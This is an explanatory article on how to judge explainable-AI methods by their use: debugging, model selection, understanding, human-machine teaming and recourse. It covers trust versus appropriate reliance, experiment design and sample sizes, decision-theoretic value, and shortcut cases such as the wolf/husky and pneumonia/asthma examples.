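# Five use cases for explainable AI: debugging, model selection, mental models, human-machine teaming and recourse

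## What are the five use cases, and why judge explanations by use?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that produces explanations of why a machine-learning model gave a certain output or how it behaves in general. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) credits the name to a project by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The aim is much older. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had a component that explained its advice.

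A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. Nobody writes the numbers in the rule by hand; a training procedure sets them by fitting the rule to past cases. Suppose a lender has trained a model on its old loans and arrived at this:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 0.8 × late payments + 0.5

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and the lender approves every application that scores 0 or more. One applicant earns 40, owes 30 and has one late payment. Her score is 2.0 − 3.0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −1.3, so the lender refuses her.

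### Kinds of explanation

Anyone can read this model directly, because the formula shows that debt lowers the score and by how much. A large neural network can contain billions of such numbers, and reading them one by one explains little. For these models, researchers compute a post hoc explanation, in which a second algorithm works out something about the trained model's behaviour. Martens and colleagues note the irony of using one complicated algorithm to explain another. The second algorithm can also misdescribe the first. In one of their examples, an explanation of a credit decision cites the applicant's employment stability, although the model doesn't use it.

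Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The lender's formula is one example, since it shows that each extra thousand dollars of debt lowers any applicant's score by 0.10 points. A local explanation covers one output, such as this applicant's −1.3.

The most common local explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Contributions are measured against a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the lender's average applicant, who earns 60, owes 20, has no late payments and scores 1.5. In a model that adds up weighted features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between this applicant's value and the average applicant's.

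| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 60 | 0.05 | −1.0 |
| Debt | 30 | 20 | −0.10 | −1.0 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to −2.8, which is the change from 1.5 to −1.3. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, extends this additive breakdown to models whose features interact and so have no single weight to multiply by.

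The explanation depends on the choice of comparison. If we compare the same applicant with someone who earns 40, owes 10 and has no late payments, the total is again −2.8, because that person also scores 1.5. But now income contributes nothing, debt contributes −2.0 and the late payment contributes −0.8. Her income therefore appears to be a reason for the refusal in the first comparison but not in the second, although the arithmetic is correct in both.

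A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to differ for the output to differ, without using a comparison person. If this applicant's debts were 17 instead of 30, she would score exactly 0 and the lender would approve her. An income of 66 would have the same result.

Example-based explanations show other cases instead of numbers about the case being explained. In the loan example, that might be a past applicant who earned 42, owed 25, had no late payments and got the loan with a score of 0.1. Concept-based explanations use ideas that are not inputs to the model. If the lender replaced its formula with a neural network that processed raw bank transactions, a researcher could test whether activity inside the network tracks something like "irregular income", and how much the score depends on it.

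### The five uses

The lender could give half a dozen correct explanations of one refusal. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020), a position paper for a visual analytics workshop, argues that nobody can tell which explanation is good until somebody says what it is for. Developers can score a model against known right answers, but there is usually no known right answer for an explanation, so they can't measure its error. The paper compares explanations to charts. Visualisation researchers have no direct test of whether a chart is correct, but they can test whether people do a task better with the chart than without it. Davis and colleagues want to measure an explanation's utility in the same way, as the improvement in performance on a stated task compared with a control group that sees the model's output without the explanation.

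They name five broad uses, each with its own questions. The table restates those questions in plain words and shows what each would mean at the lender.

| Use | Question | At the lender | Who asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging and validation | Does the model work as designed, and why does it make mistakes? | Does the score depend on some quirk of the old loan records? | Developers |
| Model selection | Which model is best, beyond what simple performance scores show? | Which of two scoring models should go into service? | Developers, end users |
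| Mental model and understanding | How does the model behave, and is there something to learn from it? | What happens to the score if debt rises by 5? | Developers, end users, affected persons |
| Human-machine teaming | Can a person do the task better with the model than either could alone? | Do loan officers who see the score make better decisions? | End users |
| Feedback, challenging and prescription | How does someone challenge or correct a decision about them, and what should they change to get a better one? | Is the late payment an error in the file? How much debt must the applicant pay off? | Affected persons |

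End users are the people who choose or apply a model, here the loan officers. The affected persons are the applicants, whom Davis and colleagues call "imposed users" because the model's decisions affect them whether or not they chose to use it. Davis and colleagues deliberately separated this group from end users, though they otherwise closely follow an earlier classification that did not.

The fifth use covers two different requests, recourse and contestation. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the model as it is and asks what to change in order to be approved. Disputing the late payment is contestation, because the applicant is claiming that the decision was wrong. Telling applicants how much debt to pay off helps with recourse but doesn't help them show that the file contains an error.

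The lender's three attributions show how much the use matters. The values −1.0, −1.0 and −0.8 are useful to a developer, because a large contribution from an absurd input, such as the day of the week, would show her where to look for a fault. They are less useful to the applicant. Income and debt weigh equally, but nothing in the list shows that paying off 13 would be enough, and she can't change the late payment because it is in the past. The loan officer has to decide whether this refusal is one of the model's mistakes. The numbers help him only if he knows something that isn't in the model's data, such as that the bank recorded the late payment by accident.

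Martens and colleagues reach a similar position by considering the harm explanations can do. They argue that what makes an explanation good depends on the goal, the recipient and the circumstances. Several of their examples involve credit. In one, a refused applicant receives a SHAP list of 100 features, when the useful fact is that $200 more income would have secured the loan. In another, a credit officer receives the 20 most important features, does not understand the values and decides that income must be the only reason for the refusal. From then on, the officer ignores the model, although it would have improved the bank's lending. These are illustrations, not experiments, but in each the explanation could be accurate and still be wrong for the person who received it.

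### The case against measuring trust

Davis and colleagues wrote the paper because much of the field was judging explanations by trust rather than by how well they helped people with a task. Researchers often asked people how much they trusted the model after seeing an explanation. The paper attributes this focus on trust to history.

Their account begins with recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products to customers. In 2000 Herlocker and colleagues called these systems black boxes and tested which explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation. Bilgic and Mooney wrote in 2005 that users must trust and accept recommendations to benefit from them. By 2006 Pu and Chen were describing their subject as the design of "trust-inducing interfaces". The people who built these systems understood them and could debug them like any other code. They needed explanations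 to win over customers and companies, so it made sense to measure acceptance.

Later, even the people who built AI systems could not fully explain them. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, reached an error rate of 15.3% in the field's main competition. Within about a year, researchers were trying to look inside it because nobody could explain why such networks performed so well. Researchers now needed explanations for their own use too, but they kept the habit of measuring trust.

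Davis and colleagues date the next shift to August 2016, when DARPA announced its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme and brought the phrase "appropriate trust" into common use among researchers. On this view, people should trust a model only when it deserves it, and their distrust is a good result if the model is inaccurate and they can see that. Davis and colleagues consider this an improvement but still find trust too ambiguous to build experiments on. As a sign of how inaccurate people's expectations can be, they cite a study of image classifiers in which participants predicted that the system would be correct in 67.3% of cases, when it was correct in 42.9%.

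Davis and colleagues worry mainly about designers aiming directly at trust. For example, the lender might test two screens for its loan officers, one showing the attributions and the other showing a fluent, reassuring paragraph that would read equally well beside a right or wrong score. If the officers report more trust after the second, researchers who measure trust will recommend it, even if the officers' lending decisions got no better or got worse. Davis and colleagues call this "metric hacking". They think trust should come from experience with a system that works, and that researchers should measure it only in long studies of the whole system in real use.

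The history explains where the habit came from but doesn't show that it is wrong. The authors suspect metric hacking, but they report no experiment of their own in which a design raised trust that the model's performance didn't justify. The argument is still strong, because it requires only that a trust rating can rise while performance stays flat, and nothing in how such ratings work rules that out. The older motive also persists. When Martens and colleagues list the purposes of explanation in 2025, they still put winning acceptance for a system first.

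### Trust as behaviour

Defenders of trust as a measure can reply that Davis and colleagues partly agree with them. For the teaming use, Davis and colleagues propose a task in which people accept or reject a model's outputs and the experimenter scores the final decisions. They say this task calibrates appropriate trust. The two sides differ largely on whether to ask people about their trust or watch what they do.

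*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Users can trust a system too much and rely on it when it is wrong (overtrust), or trust it too little and ignore it when it is right (disuse). An explanation can reduce overtrust by exposing a faulty output, and disuse by showing that an output is sound. Much of the literature covers only the second effect and assumes that explanations raise trust. The evidence for that assumption is mixed, as one would expect if some explanations expose real faults, because trust ought to fall when they do. So a rise or fall in trust can't be read as success or failure without knowing whether the model deserved that trust.

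The same survey proposes treating distrust as a separate dimension, not as low trust. A loan officer could expect the score to help him in most cases and still watch for the one where it does harm. The idea is attractive to anyone worried about overtrust, though Visser and colleagues acknowledge that there have been few attempts to test it.

By 2026 the behavioural version had a literature of its own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow a model when it is right and not when it is wrong. The simpler way of measuring looks only at final decisions. Its weakness is that an officer who ends up agreeing with a correct score may have reached the same answer without it. The stricter way has people decide first, then see the model's output, then decide again, and it counts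 only the cases where the two disagreed and one of them was right:

- relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person was wrong at first and the model right, and the person switched to the right answer;
- relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person was right at first and the model wrong, and the person held firm.

If an officer is initially wrong and the score is right in 20 cases, and he switches in 15, his relative AI reliance is 75%. If he is initially right and the score is wrong in 10 cases, and he keeps his answer in 4, his relative self-reliance is 40%. He usually accepts good advice but often fails to reject bad advice, and asking how much he trusts the model would not have revealed this difference. Of the 22 experiments, 10 used the stricter approach and 10 used the simpler one. Twenty tested lay people or crowd workers, so the experiments provide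 little evidence about professionals such as loan officers.

Questionnaires are a weak substitute for any of this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The behavioural measure counted only whether people followed the advice, regardless of whether it was right.

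Even a behavioural score can mislead when it combines cases where a model's advice is right with cases where it is wrong, because the score can rise simply when people follow a mostly accurate model more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to a model's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading its gain as a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

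Explanations can help people accept correct advice but make them worse at rejecting wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people shown explanations containing examples were better at switching to correct advice than people shown feature-based explanations, but worse at resisting wrong advice than people shown no explanation. The confidence intervals are wide and only just exclude zero, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) was more encouraging. It found that overreliance fell more when the explanation made the model's mistake easier to spot. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they stood to gain from it.

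Most of Davis and colleagues' objections to trust don't apply to appropriate trust when it is measured this way. If a reassuring paragraph made officers accept every score, relative self-reliance would fall, and the experimenter would see it. But this measures utility for only one of the five uses, teaming. It is of little use to the applicant, who has no advice to accept or reject, or to the developer looking for a fault.

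It also depends on knowing which outputs were right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibrating trust suits problems with fixed options and goals, where somebody can say what the correct answer was, and that researchers have stretched it to medical, legal and personal decisions where nobody can. They add that studies measure "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance" in largely the same way, so using the second term doesn't avoid the problem. The same objection applies to any task that scores people against a right answer. The lender, for example, eventually learns whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell which refusals were mistakes.

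## How can one tell whether an explanation has helped?

If explanations are valuable because they help people do a task better, the natural test is a controlled experiment in which everyone does the same task but only a randomly chosen group gets the explanation. Davis and colleagues call this design the gold standard. They treat the person, the machine and the explanation as separate components, and list four combinations to measure.

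### The four conditions

Suppose the lender takes old loans whose outcomes it knows and has its officers predict which borrowers repaid. This avoids the problem of refused applicants, but it tests the officers only on people the lender approved. The results below are invented.

| Condition | What happens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | Officers read the application | 70% |
| Machine only | The lender follows the score automatically | 85% |
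| Human + machine | Officers read the application and the score | 83% |
| Human + machine + explanation | Officers also see the attributions | 86% |

The explanation added 3 points, the difference between the last two rows. If the lender had compared officers who had both the score and the explanation with officers who had neither, it would have found a gain of 16 points, but 13 of those come from the score alone.

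Comparing the officers with the machine-only row shows whether they improve on the score. Without the attributions, they do 2 points worse than the score they are reading, so they must be too often overruling it when it is right. With the attributions, they beat it by 1 point, and the lender has to decide whether that point is worth the officers' time. If they had reached only 84%, the explanation would still have helped them, but the lender would have got more decisions right by following the score automatically.

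Researchers can sometimes leave out the human-only condition. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people identified a tree's species from a picture of one leaf, which hardly anybody can do unaided. People who saw the model's answer did about as well as the model alone, and people who also saw an explanation did better than either. Davis and colleagues read the first result as a sign of overtrust. That seems harsh, since people who know nothing about leaves have good reason to defer to the model.

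*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. People alone were right 46% of the time, people with an AI's recommendation 68%, and people with a recommendation and an explanation 74%. The experimenters had set the simulated AI to be right 75% of the time, so the explanation added 6 percentage points but did not make the team more accurate than the AI alone.

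### How many decisions does it take?

A gain of 3 points is hard to distinguish from luck. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of decisions each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.86 × 0.14) ÷ (0.86 − 0.83)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that an explanation with no effect would produce a "significant" difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of a significant result if the 3-point gain is real. The second bracket measures how much individual decisions vary. This gives 7.84 × 0.2615 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,280 decisions per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting smaller gains takes many more decisions. Detecting the 1-point lead over the machine would take about 19,500 per group.

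The 2,280 decisions in each group have to be independent. The lender could collect that many by having 95 officers judge 24 loans each, but decisions by the same officer are correlated because some officers are more accurate than others. Another decision from the same officer therefore adds less information than one from a new officer. The standard correction multiplies the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per officer and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same officer. With 24 decisions per officer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.3, so the lender needs about 314 officers per group instead of 95.

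The effect can be even larger. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, asked crowd workers whether raising one input would raise a model's output. Twenty people answered 15 questions each with the help of LIME, a method that explains one output by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour around it. They were right 69.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of ±12.4 points. Three hundred independent answers would have given about ±5.2, so these 300 gave only as much information as about 53 independent ones. In the group without explanations, the interval was ±5.6, close to what independent answers would give. Those people were all more or less guessing, whereas some of the LIME group had learned to use the explanation and others hadn't. The benefit of an explanation is therefore harder to measure when it helps only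 some people.

Buçinca and colleagues' 6-point gain is less certain than it looks, for the same reason. They analyzed 2,016 answers from 84 people as if the answers were independent, and only 19 of those people were in the group without explanations. A correlation of only about 0.015 between answers from the same person would make the result non-significant. However, they repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and report the same main results.

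### When the difference is not significant

Davis and colleagues propose a strict rule for testing the hypothesis that an explanation is useful. If the groups with and without the explanation don't differ significantly, the experiment has falsified the hypothesis.

This is a mistake, because a small experiment will usually miss a real effect. Suppose the attributions raise accuracy from 83% to 86%, and the lender collects 300 independent decisions per group. The experiment has a 17% chance of producing a significant result, so a lender following the rule would declare a useful explanation useless about five times out of six. With a smaller experiment, this would happen even more often.

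A confidence interval shows how uncertain the result is. If the lender observed exactly the 3-point gain with 300 decisions per group, the 95% interval would run from −2.8 to +8.8 points, so the explanation could be slightly harmful or very helpful. With 2,280 per group, the interval would run from +0.9 to +5.1.

To show that an explanation makes no practical difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They first fix the smallest effect that would matter, say 2 points, and conclude "no practical difference" only if the data rule out both a gain and a loss of that size. In the common version, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −2 and +2. If the explanation truly has no effect, the lender needs about 6,000 independent decisions per group for an 80% chance of showing that any difference is smaller than 2 points. That is more than twice the number it needs to detect a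 3-point gain.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) re-analysed earlier experiments on human-machine teams and found some narrow intervals around zero, from −1 to +1 point. Even when the effect is clearly close to zero, the explanation may have been bad, or the task may have left nothing for any explanation to improve.

### What could an explanation add at best?

Guo and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2026, separate these two causes with decision theory. They describe a task by four things, and one of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy:

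- the state is the fact the doctor doesn't know, here whether the patient has the disease;
- the action is what she chooses, a biopsy or no biopsy;
- the utility is the score for each combination, here 1 for a biopsy on a sick patient, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy one and 0.5 for no biopsy;
- the signal is everything she sees before choosing, such as a chest radiograph, a model's risk score and an explanation of that score.

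They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal goes with each state and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Write R(V) for this reasoner's average score after seeing signal V:

R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

R(∅) is the score with no signal, R(X) is the score after seeing the patient's features, and R(H) is the score after seeing only the decisions that real people made without the explanation. B is the average score of the real people. The paper uses these scores to define three values of an explanation.

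| Value | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(H) | 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04 |
| Behavioural | B with explanation − B without | 0.58 − 0.56 = 0.02 |

In the invented example, 40% of patients have the disease. Someone who knows only this does best by never ordering a biopsy, which scores 0.50. The radiographs divide the patients into two equal groups, and 70% of the first group and 10% of the second are sick. Ordering biopsies only for the first group scores 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60. Without the explanation, the doctors also order biopsies for half the patients, but only 62% of those are sick, so they score 0.56. With the explanation, they score 0.58.

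The behavioural value is the comparison between Davis and colleagues' last two conditions, and the other two values help show how large it is. The radiographs could provide a gain of 0.10, and the doctors had already captured 0.06 of that on their own. The explanation added 0.02, which is a fifth of the total but half of the 0.04 that remained.

The theoretic value depends only on the task, not on the explanation. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recommends checking it first, because if even an ideal reasoner gains little from looking at individual cases, researchers can't use the task to show that an explanation is good. Next, researchers should collect some decisions from people without the explanation and check the human-complementary value. They should run the full experiment only if both values are large.

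For the biopsy example, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest radiographs, and relied on blood tests to establish which patients had heart trouble. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, so an explanation could help. The baseline must have been close to 0.5, the score for never ordering a biopsy.

The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. The researchers generated the human decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, so we can infer little about clinicians from this value. If doctors had made the decisions, it would mean that they captured almost none of the available gain. The 0.12 is an estimate that depends on how the researchers grouped the images. Every radiograph is unique, so a reasoner who had memorised each one with its outcome would appear perfect. To avoid this, the researchers grouped similar images and checked the result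 on cases they had held back.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Of the three formulas, only the one for behavioural value mentions the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that this has to be so for explanations that an algorithm computes from the input and the prediction:

R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction)

In the loan example, anyone who has the application and the score could run the attribution algorithm and get the same −1.0, −1.0 and −0.8, so these numbers add no new information about whether the applicant will repay. The proof rests on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more informative. By the same argument, the prediction also adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who sees every input the model sees.

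The result assumes that the reasoner sees the model's inputs. If the lender hid the applicant's debts from its officers, they would learn something new from an attribution for debt. The result also assumes one fixed model. A developer may want to know which of two training sets produced a model, and an explanation based on the model's internal activity could then contain information that the input and output lack. Guo and colleagues ask a question of this kind in their test of sparse autoencoders. The proof therefore applies mainly to teaming, where the unknown is a fact about the patient or the borrower, and much less to debugging.

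In human-machine teaming, anyone who expects an explanation to help is assuming that people fall short of the ideal. The paper describes two ways they might. Some people read the input badly, and an explanation can make the relevant part easier to see. Others judge the odds correctly but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation lets them compare the model's reasons with their own and decide how far to rely on its output.

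Both kinds of people need some knowledge to begin with. A new loan officer who doesn't know how debt relates to repayment can't tell a sensible attribution from a silly one. He would be better off with a direct statement of how likely the score is to be right. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such statements as explainable AI.

Some readers who replied to Hullman's post objected to the framework's need for a utility function. One imagined a loan officer who learns from an explanation that the model rejected an applicant because being trans made her job less secure, and who grants the loan anyway. If utility counts only repayment, the explanation made the decision worse, but the reader would say it let the officer act on a value the designers had left out. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases where the designers have misspecified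 the decision problem.

### Faithfulness scores, proxy tasks and self-ratings

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers often use substitutes. The cheapest is a faithfulness score, which measures how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. A typical test alters the features the explanation ranks highest and records how much the output changes. This needs no participants, and it would catch an explanation that cites employment stability when the model doesn't use it.

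A faithful explanation can still be useless. The refused applicant's attributions were perfectly faithful but gave her little help in getting the loan. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) cites studies in which people without technical training found little to act on in explanations from methods that do well on algorithmic tests.

The next step up is a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for the real one. Often people predict the model's output instead of making a decision with its help. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether proxy tasks work, using their meal photographs and two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar meals that the AI had put in the same category, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

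In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of those who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more.

In the real task, people gave higher ratings to explanations that showed ingredients than to those that showed similar meals. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time if they saw ingredients and 63% of the time if they saw similar meals. A researcher who relied on the ratings would therefore have chosen the explanation that left people worse at catching errors. Relying on accuracy in the proxy task wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because it didn't differ between the explanations.

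Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from attention. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when making their own decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy experiment. Talking about the explanations had presumably made them pay attention. But 11 people are too few to settle the matter, and the explanations in the two main experiments also differed slightly in wording.

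When a developer wants to know how a model behaves, prediction is her real goal rather than a proxy for it, so a prediction experiment measures the right thing. It is a mistake to assume that the result also applies to people who are making decisions.

Self-ratings were unreliable in a second setting. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on matching papers to reviewers, in which explanation methods highlighted parts of the text. Most participants who saw highlights found them helpful, yet they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score.

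### Simulated users

Chen and colleagues replace the participants with a second machine-learning model. They train it to answer the question a participant would face, using exactly what the participant would see, such as a loan application and its attributions. They then test this simulated user on new cases. If it can't learn to answer correctly, the explanation probably doesn't contain the necessary information, and the researchers can avoid the cost of testing it on people.

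They compared simulated users with real ones on three tasks. The human results for the first task come from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal, and those for the other two come from crowd workers.

| Question | Information shown | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model output? | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Will the output rise if this input rises? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
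| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Did the training data contain a certain error? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated users and the people agreed each time on which explanation method was best, and the best method depended on the question. LIME was much better than SHAP for working out what happens when an input rises, but much worse for finding the data error. This is good evidence for judging an explanation by how well it serves a particular use.

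The program's accuracy differs greatly from people's, however, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of how useful an explanation is to people, since it only shows whether the explanation contains the necessary information. On the second question, LIME's explanations contained nearly all of that information, but people still answered wrongly 30% of the time. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with users, likewise considers it unrealistic for now to replace people with simulations, because biases in human thinking also affect decisions.

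A simulated user is also hard to mislead, since training teaches it what each number means, whereas people have to guess. Many would take a positive SHAP value to mean that raising the input raises the output, which needn't be true. The crowd workers with SHAP did worse than chance on that question, which suggests that some of them drew that wrong conclusion, although they weren't significantly worse than the group without explanations.

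Screening can also reject useful explanations. Guo and colleagues point out that information with little predictive value of its own can still help people use what they know. A warning that the model is unreliable doesn't show whether a borrower will repay, but it might prompt an experienced loan officer to trust her own judgement. A simulated user that saw only the warning would score badly, so the researchers might discard the warning.

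Outside these tasks, the method has been checked against a real application once. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared simulated users with an earlier experiment on fraud detection. Neither the simulation nor the experiment found a significant difference between three explanation methods. This agreement is only weak evidence for the method, because the comparison had limited statistical power.

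### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Papers on explainable AI rarely test their explanations with people, according to Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which 253 had words in their title or abstract that suggested tests or interviews with people. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported some kind of human study.

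The true share is almost certainly higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required phrases such as "human experiment", "user test" or "user feedback". It did not include "user study", the most common name for such work, so a paper whose abstract used only that term was counted as untested. The total also includes papers that mention explainable AI without claiming that their explanations help anyone, which lowers the measured share.

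Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. But they didn't read a sample of the 18,001 papers their search left out, so nobody knows what the factor is. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. That share is nearly thirty times what Suh and colleagues found, though for a more select group of papers.

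The 128 studies also vary in quality. Thirteen don't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In many studies, the evaluation amounted to asking people whether they found the system explainable, or whether they preferred its explanation to an obviously worse one.

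## Can explanations show developers that a model relies on the wrong thing?

A developer who debugs a model wants to know whether it works as designed and why it makes mistakes. Good test results can't answer these questions, because test data usually come from the same source as the training data. A model may rely on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in those data but has no real connection with the task. Such a model can score well on both the training and test data and fail only in use.

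Davis and colleagues propose three tasks for measuring whether explanations help:

- Name the cause of an error. Researchers collect a model's mistakes and agree on a reason for each, such as a partly hidden object or a lack of similar training examples. Participants then try to name the reason, with or without an explanation.
- Judge whether more training data would help. Participants see how a model scores on several datasets and say whether training on one more of them would improve it significantly. The researchers can check the answer by training the model both ways.
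- Describe a shortcut. Participants study a model that, for example, identifies boats by the water around them, and the researchers check whether they notice. The control group sees many right and wrong outputs, so that it has a fair chance of working out the shortcut from behaviour alone.

A developer can often find out whether more training data would help without an explanation, by training on half her data, then on all of it, and comparing the scores. An explanation is more useful for deciding what kind of data to collect. If the model relies on water to identify boats, thousands more photographs of boats at sea won't teach it to recognise a boat on a trailer.

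### The famous cases

In the best-known experiment on shortcuts, the inventors of LIME trained a classifier on only 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers had built a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice.

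The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw the classifier's answers for ten photographs. It got eight right but mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each image that mattered most to the output.

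| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is too large to be luck, but the experiment had no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look at the photographs, without any explanation. It was also an easy case, since the snow was obvious and nearly half of the students had already thought of it.

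Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that became a scientific sensation around 1900 because it could supposedly count, but was in fact reacting to unintended cues from its questioners. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, describe an image classifier with a similar fault, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They gave each pixel a score so that the scores added up to the model's output, much as the lender's attributions do. On some horse pictures, the high scores lay in the lower left corner, over a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that the organisers and participants of a competition that used these photographs had overlooked the tags for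 many years.

The scores led Lapuschkin and colleagues to suspect that the classifier relied on the tag, so they tested this by editing the images. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's support for "horse" fell considerably. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network trained for the same task. The edits are better evidence than the scores because they show directly that the tag changes the classifier's output.

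The pneumonia case is older and involved no post hoc explanation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another model, made of readable rules, contained the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have treated asthmatics as outpatients, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

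The project's members assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have received extra care, which would make them look safe to send home. The members chose logistic regression, a weighted formula like the lender's. Its weight for asthma was wrong too, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

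Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect, delete or redraw each part. This model also treated asthma as lowering the risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that early, aggressive treatment was again the reason. The model was at least as accurate as the less readable methods they compared it with. If we pick at random one patient who died and one who survived, it gives the higher risk to the one who died 85.7% of the time, against 84.6% for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

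The case is a good argument for readable models but weaker evidence for post hoc explanations. An attribution for the neural network might have shown the same fault, if it described the network correctly. Either way, somebody had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous in order to recognize the fault.

### Leaked data

Developers also use explanations to find data leakage, where a model learns from information that won't be available when the model is used. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, illustrate this with an early-warning system for police departments. The system predicts which officers are most likely to be involved in an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force, in the next year, so that the department can offer them training or counselling.

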